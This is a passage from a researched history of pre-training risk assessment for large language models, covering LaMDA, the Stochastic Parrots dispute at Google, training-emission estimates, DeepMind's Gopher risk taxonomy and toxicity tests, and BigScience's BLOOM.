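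This result makes it harder to say whether Google should have trained a smaller model, because a larger one could be safer once it had the additional training. But Google could have tested whether safety training worked on the 8-billion-parameter version before committing to one 17 times as large. The paper uses the smaller versions to measure the effect of scale, and does not describe any point at which their results could have stopped the largest run.

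The safety score also had limits, many of which the researchers acknowledged:

- It combined all the rules, so it could not distinguish a model that insulted people from one that gave bad medical advice.
- The rules were written for the United States, where all the participants lived.
- Most people who tried to provoke the model found common problems, so rare but severe ones could have gone unnoticed.

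Thoppilan and colleagues left two further risks to future research: that LaMDA might manipulate users or exploit their trust, and that people might use it maliciously. OpenAI had given malicious use as its main reason for withholding GPT-2 three years earlier. The LaMDA team did warn that people might not realise they were talking to a machine, and that someone might use such a model to impersonate a particular person, whereas Google's earlier paper on Meena had measured success by how human the chatbot seemed.

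### Checking facts with a search system

A chatbot can also do harm by stating falsehoods convincingly. To reduce this risk, the team trained LaMDA to draft a reply, query a search system, a calculator and a translator, and revise the draft using the results. In one conversation, the draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, which was implausible because his career ended around the time hers began. After searching, LaMDA replaced the claim with a statement that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement and a link to a source.

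The researchers tested this on 784 turns of conversation. Known sources supported 73.2 per cent of the replies that made claims about the world, though the researchers noted that even a supported claim might be wrong if its source was. When they had LaMDA play Mount Everest for students, about 30 per cent of its replies contained facts that they could not trace to a known source. People still found 65 per cent of LaMDA's replies as Mount Everest helpful, compared with 18 per cent of those from the version without additional training.

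Those figures gave Google a reason not to offer LaMDA as a source of information. Thoppilan and colleagues called it "not the final version" and presented their method as a recipe for future products. Journalists later reported that Google's executives had refused to release its chatbots publicly for safety and fairness reasons. These reports fit the published evidence, but they concern the release of finished models and do not show that anyone had considered refusing to train them.

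### The AI Principles and internal review

In 2018 Google adopted a set of AI Principles, which included commitments to avoid unintended harm and unfair bias. Thoppilan and colleagues derived LaMDA's safety objectives from these two commitments. This is the clearest link between the principles and one of Google's large language models. The team used the objectives to judge the model's replies and to train it to give safer ones, but the paper does not present the principles as a condition for starting the training run.

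Google also reviewed research papers internally before publication. According to Shevlane, the company could block a paper, though it may rarely have done so, and in 2020 its reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold one back. Like Microsoft's review, Google's began when researchers planned to publish, so it could have led the company to withhold Meena's weights but not to make the model smaller.

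Companies like Google also employed ethics specialists, lawyers and public relations staff who could raise concerns, and managers with the authority to act on them. A doctoral student at a European university told Shevlane that a company can say, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can ...". Managers could have used that authority over training as well as publication, but no known public document about Google's language models of this period records them using it to examine, delay or shrink a large training run.

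### Free computing for copies of GPT-2

Google could also influence what other people trained. It gave researchers and start-ups free access to its TPUs through the TensorFlow Research Cloud programme. Shevlane found that the teams behind Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, as well as Connor Leahy, had all trained their models on Google's cloud.

Leahy received his first access to the chips without saying what he would use them for. He had almost given up on copying GPT-2, because the chips did not have enough memory, when the programme's staff asked him for feedback. He told them about the project and said he would need a full TPU pod, a large group of linked chips. They offered him one, and gave him more after he wrote publicly about the project.

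Leahy suspected that someone on the team found it funny and wanted to see what would happen. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students behind OpenGPT-2, explained it more convincingly. He said GPT-2 was good marketing for TPUs while they were still the easiest chips to train it on. Developers write training code for a particular kind of chip, so a company that wanted to build on the published work would probably rent TPUs from Google.

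According to Gokaslan, Google's staff also knew the project was sensitive. They were happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly. Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention, and they did not want a news story about, in his words, "Google giving out lots of dangerous compute". This is one participant's recollection, and bad publicity may have worried the staff more than misuse. But his account suggests that they had considered how the public might see the risk and still helped.

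These staff made their decision before training, unlike the reviewers of a finished paper. They could have asked what the model was for, who would be able to download it and whether OpenAI had been consulted, and refused the chips if the answers were poor. Five months after the students released OpenGPT-2, Google cited safety and bias when it held back Meena. Different teams made the two decisions, which may fully explain the contrast. The programme later supported EleutherAI's open counterparts to GPT-3, so Google was still helping others publish large language models while keeping its own chatbots private.

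## The Stochastic Parrots paper and Google's response to it

In March 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at a conference on fairness in computing. The paper was about whether anyone should keep making language models bigger, whereas the assessments described so far mostly concerned one developer's model and who should get to use it. Bender and her co-authors asked "How big is too big?" and wanted developers to consider the question before they started building.

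Bender and McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a draft of this paper. Shmitchell was a joking pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader.

### The case against ever larger models

Bender and colleagues discussed environmental harm first. They cited an estimate that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That estimate turned out to be badly wrong, but they were also concerned about who would be harmed. Climate change hits the poorest communities first, while most language technology serves people who are already well off and speak a well-supported language. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger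 English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi. High costs also keep poorer researchers out of the field.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a larger collection of text is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from the forum Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users in 2016 were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls. Harassment drives some groups off the big sites, and the blogs where they talk instead attract fewer links, so software that collects pages by following links is less likely to find those blogs. The list of obscene words that Google used to filter T5's training data included "twink", so the filter would also have discarded pages from forums run by and for gay people.

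Training text also goes out of date. Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in how people talk about, for example, police violence. They also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect too much text to describe afterwards. Without a description, it is hard to trace a harmful pattern to its cause.

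Bender and colleagues also worried that research effort was being wasted. About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three major conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Much of this work measured how well such models did on tests of language understanding, but other researchers had shown that the models were exploiting accidental clues in the questions. Bender and colleagues thought the effort might have gone into methods that need less text and work for more of the world's languages.

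The paper's title reflects its view that a language model produces text by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". People still find meaning in the fluent result because they imagine someone who intended to communicate it. With a model there is no such person, and nobody answers for whether the text is true.

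Bender and colleagues expected several kinds of harm. Readers could absorb stereotypes, and later models could learn them again from machine-written text. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with posts from imaginary sympathisers. Two of the Middlebury researchers who had studied GPT-2 had already got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist. Attackers could use a model to extract personal information from its training text. Bender and colleagues also mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The case shows how dangerous misplaced trust can be, but the mistranslation of a short phrase is weak evidence about large language models in particular.

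### What developers should do before building

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to examine possible harms early, before becoming "deeply committed to their ideas" and less willing to change course. They made four main proposals.

The easiest to carry out is to work out the environmental and financial costs first. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give a formula that needs only figures a developer has or can estimate in advance:

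$$\text{emissions} = \text{chips} \times \text{hours} \times \text{power per chip} \times \text{PUE} \times \text{emissions per kWh}$$

PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so it accounts for overheads such as cooling. Training GPT-3 took about 3.5 million chip-hours at 330 watts per chip. With a PUE of 1.10, that makes 1,287 megawatt-hours. At the American average of 0.429 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 552 tonnes.

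Patterson and his co-authors, most of whom worked at Google, report that some colleagues who read early drafts of their paper switched to a cleaner data centre to train a large language model. An estimate made in advance can therefore change a training run, though they mention only a change of location.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they can thoroughly document. This could be its most restrictive proposal. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of text hold very roughly 95 billion words, which would take one person about 700 years to read without a break. If thorough documentation means that people read the text, the rule would have prevented developers from training any model on that much of it. The rule is feasible if software can do most of the documentation. Researchers who examined GPT-2's training data found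 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned sections of Reddit, and OpenAI could have made a similar count before training.

Bender and colleagues recommend value sensitive design as a way to involve people whom a model might harm. It is a set of methods for identifying who will use a technology or be affected by other people's use of it, and for finding out what matters to them. One method is to convene a panel of people with direct experience of a problem, which would cost very little compared with a large training run. They say developers can still examine the most likely uses of a model that has no fixed use, even though it has no obvious group of affected people. For example, OpenAI could have asked teachers about machine-written essays before GPT-3. Bender and colleagues leave open the harder problem of what to do if the panel objects.

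"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also suggests a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. The team can do this before the model is finished, and it considers alternatives to its plan as well. But the people imagining the failure are usually the ones who want to build the model, so they may not look very hard for problems.

A developer that did all this would have examined the harms early and with outsiders' help, but it still might not have been willing to stop. Bender and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but they name no model size, level of emissions, amount of undocumented text or kind of objection that should end a project. Their firmest warning is that applications meant to imitate humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". A year earlier, Google had judged its chatbot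 Meena by how human it seemed.

### The review at Google

Google could have considered these arguments while its own employees were still writing the paper. Seven people worked on it, five of them at Google. Slides that Bender presented in 2022 list Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as co-authors alongside Gebru and McMillan-Major. The acknowledgments thank Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI.

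In late 2020 a Google manager, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, explained the company's reasons in an email to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it and an email by Gebru. Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and "ignored too much relevant research", such as later work on making models more efficient and reducing their biases. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he also complained that the authors had sent the paper for review only a day before the deadline, when the standard was two weeks. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru and members of her former team disputed his claim that the paper fell short of Google's standards.

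Gebru objected to how Google had made the decision. In her email to an internal group for women in AI research and their allies, she wrote that someone privileged could block a paper "with zero conversation". She urged colleagues to look for ways to put outside pressure on the company.

The two sides agree on much of what happened next. Gebru told Google she would not retract the paper without further discussion and would otherwise resign after an appropriate amount of time, according to Data Center Dynamics. Her conditions included learning who had taken part in the review. She later tweeted that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Google answered that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her email.

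Gebru had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions, and Google made her leave at once. Google says she resigned, while Gebru says Dean fired her. More than 1,400 Google employees backed her. An open letter quoted in ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'* accused Google of "research censorship" and "a retaliatory firing".

In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The published paper carried four names. According to its acknowledgments, an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove theirs.

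Google required some papers to pass an additional review for "sensitive topics". The Verge Today (2020) reported that employees who wanted to test the company's services for bias first had to consult its legal, public relations and policy teams.

Dean may have been right to criticize the draft's quality. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who read an early version, thought the published one was much better. But missing references are normally a reason to revise a paper, and Google asked Gebru to withdraw the draft. Its managers acted decisively against a paper about the risks of large models, but they are not on record as doing the same with a large training run. The dispute probably also made other employees more reluctant to put doubts about large models in writing, which makes the absence of such doubts from later Google papers harder to interpret.

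### The energy estimate and its correction

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) calculated the figure of 284 tonnes in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They measured how much power several models drew during training, took the training times from published papers, and assumed an average data centre and the average American mix of electricity. For the larger of the original Transformers, eight GPUs and their host machine drew about 1,515 watts for 84 hours. Multiplied by 1.58 to include data-centre overhead such as cooling, this came to 201 kilowatt-hours, or 87 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

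Strubell's group estimated that Google's automated search for a better Transformer, which tried about 15,000 candidate designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bender and colleagues mistakenly wrote that Strubell's group had itself trained a model this way and produced those emissions. A developer needs to run such a search only once to get a design that it can use for many models. The group's estimate for training a single Transformer was more than 3,000 times smaller.

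The figure was far too high even for the search. Patterson and colleagues, who included the people who had run it, found that Strubell's group had assumed full-size candidate models. Google had used a smaller model, which cut the computation per step by a factor of about 2.3, and had given it an eighth as much text at each step. Together, these differences cut the computation by a factor of 18.7 and the emissions to 15.2 tonnes. Google's chips also did 3.3 times as much work per watt as the GPUs in the estimate, and its data centre used less energy on overheads. The final figure was 3.2 tonnes, less than an average person's emissions for a year. None of the reduction came from cleaner electricity, because the Georgia data centre's power was slightly dirtier than the American average.

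Patterson and colleagues thought the mistake was hard to avoid because the necessary details were scattered through Google's paper on the search. They published their correction in April 2021, four months after Dean, a co-author of the correction, had complained that the Stochastic Parrots draft ignored research on efficiency. His complaint was broadly right, but when he made it, Google had not yet published its data that would settle the matter.

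The correction did not make large models harmless to the climate. Patterson and colleagues also calculated the emissions from training five of them, shown here before any credit for clean energy that Google bought:

| Model | Parameters | Energy (MWh) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 86 | 47 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 232 | 96 |
| GShard | 619 billion (sparse) | 24 | 5 |
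| Switch Transformer | 1,500 billion (sparse) | 179 | 72 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 |

Training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice the mistaken figure, or about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. But the table contradicts Bender and colleagues' assumption that a model's environmental impact grows with its size. Training Meena, the smallest of the five models, emitted about twenty times as much as training GShard, which had 238 times as many parameters.

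These figures cover only the final training run. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over about six months in the logs of one of their own projects. Bender and colleagues pointed out that using a finished model can take more energy than training it. Patterson and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that running finished models accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work.

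They also answered the argument about fairness. GShard translates 100 languages into English, and it improved translation most for languages with little available text, such as Yoruba. So a very large model can serve some of the people Bender and colleagues were worried about. This defence is weaker for GPT-3, because 93 per cent of its training text was in English.

### Whether size is the problem

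Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with most of what Bender and colleagues wrote but thought they were wrong to focus on model size. He argued that small models can also waste energy, learn stereotypes and be hard to explain, so people who hear only about the dangers of size may conclude that small models are safe. Gebru replied on social media that the paper's definition of model size included the amount of training data. Goldberg answered that the paper had shown only that a large amount of text does not guarantee variety or quality, not that it does harm.

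The emissions table supports Goldberg on energy, and researchers had found stereotypes in models as small as BERT. But he went too far in writing that none of the paper's concerns was really about size. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to attacks that extract personal information from the training text. Documenting more text also takes more work. Their argument about misplaced trust depends on fluency, which increased with size: readers found it harder to recognise news articles as machine-written when larger versions of GPT-3 wrote them. A commenter under Goldberg's essay added that researchers need several GPUs to run a large model, which discourages them from studying it.

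Goldberg also thought the paper was politically one-sided, because he read it as advocating models that reflect the world as its authors believe it should be. He considered a model that reflects how people actually use language at least as legitimate, and thought they should have acknowledged that option. A model trained on text without slurs cannot recognise abuse that uses them, and a scholar comparing old texts needs the prejudices in them to remain visible.

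Several commenters replied that Bender and colleagues were describing what can happen if a model produces abusive language and someone spreads it, not prescribing how every model should behave. Goldberg added a note accepting that people could read the paper this way, in which case he had few objections to it. One commenter objected that web pages are not a fair sample of how people use language and that models may exaggerate the biases in them. Leaving the data alone does not produce a neutral model either. Another commenter pointed out that nobody asks researchers who assume bigger is better to declare this as a viewpoint.

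The paper contains a good reply to the point about slurs. Bender and colleagues criticised Google's word filter partly because it removes text in which people reclaim slurs for themselves, so they are unlikely to have wanted models that had never seen a slur.

Michael Lissack was harsher in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which he wrote before the final version of the Stochastic Parrots paper appeared. He considered "sloppy science" the kindest description of the paper's argument. He wanted the authors to present it as advocacy, state their assumptions, and weigh harms against benefits instead of just listing harms.

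His complaint about benefits has some merit. In the published version, Bender and colleagues discuss one possible benefit in detail, better automatic captions for deaf people, and suggest that developers might achieve it without ever-larger models. They do not weigh any particular model's benefits against its harms. But they were asking developers to do that, and the developers had most of the information they needed.

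### How the warnings have held up

The paper's warning about bias held up well. Seven months after the conference, Microsoft and Nvidia reported significant bias in Megatron-Turing NLG. But LaMDA's safety training showed that harmful patterns in the training text need not determine how the finished model behaves, and its search system partly addressed the concern that a model's knowledge is fixed when it is trained.

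Both sides made claims about energy that later evidence weakened. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if everyone adopted efficient designs, specialised chips, cloud data centres and clean locations. They had some evidence for this, since machine learning had stayed at 10 to 15 per cent of Google's energy use in sample weeks from 2019 to 2021, even as the company used more machine learning.

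Emissions from the largest training runs have since risen. Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American* reports estimates from an earlier AI Index of 588 tonnes for GPT-3, 5,184 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 8,930 for the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates 72,816 tonnes for Grok 4 in 2025. The research institute Epoch AI puts it at 154,000, assuming that natural gas supplied all the power. Outsiders still have to guess, as Strubell and colleagues did in 2019, but even the lower estimate for Grok 4 is about 130 times what Patterson and colleagues calculated for GPT-3. Their forecast was about the whole field and depended on everyone adopting the best practices, so the biggest runs alone cannot refute it.

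Masley argues in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* that these totals are small in context, even with a high-end estimate of 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4. A total that looks enormous next to one person's emissions may be modest when divided among millions of users. This does not answer Bender and colleagues' objection that the people who suffer the damage may not be among those users.

The paper's most contested claim is that language models work without any reference to meaning. GPT-3's arithmetic already fitted poorly with the idea that such models stitch together remembered sequences. It solved most three-digit additions, although its training text is unlikely to have contained most of the 810,000 possible sums. Test scores cannot settle whether such a model understands what a number is, which remains a philosophical question.

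In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges accepts many of the paper's ethical concerns but calls its claim about meaning either irrelevant or wrong. Another critic complains in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* that "stochastic parrot" now covers several different claims, so people keep using the phrase after some of them have been refuted.

Bender's views have changed little. In a lecture at a Toronto hospital, Bender (2023) said that language models only mimic language use and have almost no appropriate uses. In 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published a book that attacks much of the AI industry's marketing as hype. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell has since written in a blog post that whole AI systems, unlike the language models inside them, are not stochastic parrots. She still finds the phrase useful for countering the tendency to treat AI as human.

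Most of the harms in the paper, such as repeating a stereotype or revealing someone's address, can occur whether or not a model understands anything. But an assessor who thinks of the model as a parrot will mainly look for ways that fluent nonsense could mislead people, and may overlook what people could do with correct answers. Bender and colleagues did consider people asking models for "dangerous knowledge". Their example was advice on avoiding tax, and they assumed the answers would not be credible and would serve only as clues for further searching.

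## Gopher and BLOOM: risk research alongside and ahead of training

In November and December 2020, around the time Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the Stochastic Parrots draft, DeepMind was training Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It unveiled Gopher on 8 December 2021, according to AIwire's *DeepMind Experimenting with Its Nascent Gopher 280 Billion Parameter Language Model* (2021). The same month, it published a long study of the harms that language models can cause. In 2022 an international collaboration called BigScience trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, after months of work on ethics, law and the training text. Most developers of the period did far less, so if research on risk could change a large training run, it should have done so in these two projects.

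### Why DeepMind built Gopher

Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI*, traces DeepMind's interest partly to Geoffrey Irving, a lead safety researcher at OpenAI who moved to DeepMind in October 2019. He soon circulated a memo he had brought with him. It argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", roughly the idea that a system can become generally intelligent by learning from language alone. By Hao's account, it took GPT-3 to convince DeepMind to commit more resources. DeepMind finished training Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. Cameron, Shevlane's source at OpenAI, had predicted fairly accurately that the company's lead would last a year at best.

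Irving and his co-authors also had a safety argument for large models. *Scaling Language Models* calls the development of safe AI "a central motivation of our work". They argued that people use language to explain subtle wishes, so a machine meant to follow those wishes has to be able to discuss them. Several plans for supervising very capable AI depend on the same ability. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Like Dario Amodei at OpenAI, they saw their worry about future AI as a reason to build a stronger model now.

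Gopher served this purpose only partly, because the supervision plans depend on reasoning, and greater size helped Gopher least in mathematics, logic and common sense. On high-school mathematics questions with four possible answers, it scored 23.7 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

The main text of *Scaling Language Models* does not explain why the researchers chose 280 billion parameters for Gopher. They write that they took an established design and "pushed model scale". They trained six models on 300 billion tokens each, the same amount as GPT-3. The second largest had 7.1 billion parameters, so Gopher was 39 times larger, and it took about fifty times the compute to train.

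In 2022, after training more than 400 models, DeepMind researchers concluded that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The researchers chose the smaller size to use compute more efficiently, rather than to reduce harm.

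### A taxonomy that arrived after the run

DeepMind's *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas and marks each as already observed or only anticipated. Eleven of its 23 authors also worked on Gopher.

| Area | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model assumes that every family has a father, a mother and a child |
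| Information hazards | 3 | The model correctly infers something private about a person |
| Misinformation | 3 | A user acts on bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Fraudsters write personalised scams in bulk |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | People trust a chatbot too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Cheap machine writing undercuts creative work |

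Weidinger and colleagues also asked where each risk originates, because the origin can suggest when to act. For example, a model can leak private data that was in its training text, so a developer can remove the data before training, use training methods that limit what the model memorises, or restrict access to the model afterwards.

The study became a standard reference. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many published frameworks, started from a later version of the study's taxonomy, partly because other researchers cited it so often.

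Weidinger and colleagues' study of language model risks came too late to serve as a check on Gopher. They began work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, but Gopher's 38-day training run ended in December 2020. Early ideas may have reached the Gopher team through the people who worked on both. Even if the study had been finished earlier, it would not have settled whether to train the model. It covers the risks of operating language models and leaves out most harms from training them, such as energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. It also excludes benefits and any risk that depends on capabilities several years away. Weidinger and colleagues say that a full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks, and that they did not attempt one.

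The Gopher team calculated the energy use with Patterson and colleagues' formula, which a developer can also apply before a run. The 4,096 chips ran for 920 hours at 283 watts each, which comes to about 1,150 megawatt-hours with 8 per cent added for the data centre's overheads. The team estimated emissions at 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, after credit for clean energy.

### What the toxicity and bias tests found

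The researchers tested for toxicity by having each model continue about 10,000 sentence openings from web pages, 25 times each. Perspective, a widely used classifier, scored how likely people were to find each continuation rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic. The "no opening" column covers text the models wrote without a prompt.

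| Model | Training text | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | OpenAI's | 42% | 48% | 92% |
| 1.4 billion | T5's | 12% | 37% | 87% |
| 44 million | Gopher's | 20% | 37% | 85% |
| 1.4 billion | Gopher's | 19% | 44% | 91% |
| 7.1 billion | Gopher's | 13% | 36% | 87% |
| Gopher, 280 billion | Gopher's | 15% | 38% | 89% |

Gopher was hardly more toxic than the model with 7.1 billion parameters. The gap in toxicity was larger between the two models with 1.4 billion parameters, which differed only in their training text. The researchers concluded that the choice of text probably affects toxicity more than size does. A developer has to choose the text before training and can compare candidates on a small model, which takes little compute. The toxicity scores were lower for T5's text, but Google's word filter had also removed harmless pages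 from it, a possible drawback that the scores don't measure.

Larger models matched the tone of a prompt more closely, so they answered toxic prompts with more toxic text. This effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. When the researchers turned Gopher into a chatbot by starting each conversation with instructions to be respectful, toxicity no longer rose with size. But the chatbot still told discriminatory jokes and insulted the user when another team used Gopher to generate questions designed to provoke it.

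One clear safety benefit of size was better detection of toxic comments. Given 20 labelled examples, Gopher could rank a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76 per cent of the time, while the smallest models did no better than chance. But Gopher tended to mistake harmless comments about Muslims for toxic ones, so a website using it to moderate comments could have silenced people it meant to protect.

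To measure gender bias, DeepMind's researchers adapted OpenAI's test of GPT-3 to 76 occupations, using prompts such as "The sheriff was a". In OpenAI's average, a job that leaned male could cancel out one that leaned female. DeepMind's researchers avoided this by averaging the size of each lean regardless of its direction. About two-thirds of the jobs leaned male, with "carpenter" and "sheriff" among the most extreme, while "dietitian" and "receptionist" leaned strongly female. Bias did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Changing "was" to "is" in the prompt changed the trend, so this test would have been a poor basis for a rule about when to stop scaling.

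The results on dialect were more consistent. Every model was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in English associated with white Americans. Predictions for both improved at about the same rate as the models grew, so the gap remained.

Gopher's toxicity test used about a thousandth of the compute used to train it, and the same test on the 7.1-billion-parameter model would have used even less. Before committing to the big run, DeepMind could have learned most of what it later reported about toxicity, but not as much about Gopher's abilities. On a reading-comprehension exam for high-school pupils, the 7.1-billion-parameter model answered 30.6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Gopher 71.6 per cent. Small models are therefore more useful for predicting whether a larger one will be offensive than what a capable user could do with it.

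### The case for dealing with harms after training

DeepMind's researchers argued that developers can often deal with harms better after training, by adapting the model, monitoring its use or controlling access. Import AI (2021), Jack Clark's newsletter, quoted this argument the week after the announcement. The researchers gave three reasons:

- Developers rarely train a large model, so a mistake made in training takes a long time to correct, while they can quickly change what they do afterwards.
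- What counts as safe depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid insults, but a translation program has to translate them accurately.
- One model may both write text and check it, and it needs to know toxic language to recognise it.

These are good reasons not to rely on filtering alone, but weaker reasons to train first and assess later, because a developer can plan safeguards before training and test them on a small model. The researchers also accepted that any harm that can't be fixed after training will remain until the next model replaces the current one.

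DeepMind's team named two harms that developers can tackle during training: leaks of private information, and poor performance for some languages and social groups. The team made little progress on either with Gopher. Excluding computer code, more than 99 per cent of the model's training text was English, although the team had begun adding other languages to the data for a later model. The team also thought the text probably contained personal information. Methods that stop a model memorising such details had worked only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Gopher was nearly 200 times as large, a gap that a risk assessment could have identified before training.

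The team did consider some harms when it assembled the training text. Other developers had used programs that kept only pages resembling Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit. The researchers avoided this, partly because it could remove certain dialects and styles of writing. They removed sexually explicit pages but decided against filtering out other toxic content, because doing so can introduce new biases against marginalised groups. The study they cite for this, by DeepMind colleagues, dates from 2021, after the training run. They may have known its results early or found a better justification later. In the standard questionnaire about the dataset, they answered "No" when asked whether any ethical review had taken place.

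DeepMind did not release Gopher, which it intended only for its own researchers, and said nothing publicly about the model for a year. In September 2021, 73 forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best score on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. On average they expected 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Gopher, which DeepMind had finished training nine months before they made those forecasts, scored 60 per cent. Secrecy may have slowed imitators, but it also left anyone assessing the risks from outside with outdated information about what these models could do.

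### A public grant and a model the size of GPT-3

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues recount in *BLOOM* (2022) that the project began after GENCI, the French body that provides supercomputers for public research, awarded a grant for computing time on a machine called Jean Zay. Hugging Face and French language researchers launched BigScience in May 2021 with the goal of releasing a large language model to the public. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, including lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists, and they organised themselves into 30 working groups.

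Many of them had already taken different sides in the arguments about scaling. The group on broader impacts included Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had co-written the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's final report on GPT-2. It also included Aaron Gokaslan, who had released a copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the original. Mohammad Shoeybi and Shaden Smith, who had helped build Megatron-LM and Megatron-Turing NLG, worked on the engineering. Critics of large models and people who had built them therefore worked on the same project before training began, which was rare in this period.

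The grant limited BLOOM's size but did not determine it, because BigScience could use the machine time to train a larger model or to train on more text. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens imply about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth more than GPT-3. Under the rule behind Chinchilla, the same compute would have suited a model of about 60 billion parameters trained on three times as much text. DeepMind published that rule in 2022, the year BigScience trained BLOOM, so BigScience may have learned of it too late.

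Le Scao and colleagues wanted a model that performed about as well as other recent ones, and BLOOM has almost exactly as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. They probably used GPT-3 as their standard for comparison. If so, a developer that wanted to do things differently from the big companies still followed one of them in deciding how large its model should be.

The grant also gave GENCI, a public body, a say in whether the run happened. GENCI could have asked for an assessment of possible harms before granting the machine time. Le Scao and colleagues mention no such condition in their account of how the project began.

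### The charter, the data and the licence

Training began in 2022, so BigScience had at least seven months to prepare. It drew up an ethical charter that emphasised inclusivity and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility. It also researched the laws that might apply to the model outside the United States. Le Scao and colleagues write that the charter and this research guided choices throughout the project. They wrote this after BLOOM's release, but the text used to train the model supports their claim.

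That text, a collection called ROOTS, had to be in place before training could start. It consists of 498 datasets in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, whereas the text for Gopher and GPT-3 was overwhelmingly English. Le Scao and colleagues attributed the dominance of English to leaving large models to a few wealthy organisations. The charter's emphasis on diversity corresponds here to the choice of languages, which changed the model itself and could not have been made later through the terms of access.

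ROOTS also came closer than earlier collections to following Bender and colleagues' advice to gather only as much text as developers can document. Because it consists of separate datasets, people can describe each source and trace problems back to it. But ROOTS holds 1.61 terabytes of text, nearly three times as much as GPT-3's training text, and its datasets average more than 3 gigabytes each. Nobody could read all of it, so the documentation mostly describes the sources rather than the individual texts.

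The third safeguard was the Responsible AI License, or RAIL, which lets people download and use the model but forbids certain harmful uses. *Stronger Together* (2023) describes the licence as complementing the charter and the model card, a standard summary of a model's features and intended uses. BLOOM's model card of 6 July 2022 lists the licence. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), BigScience pioneered this kind of licensing for open language models.

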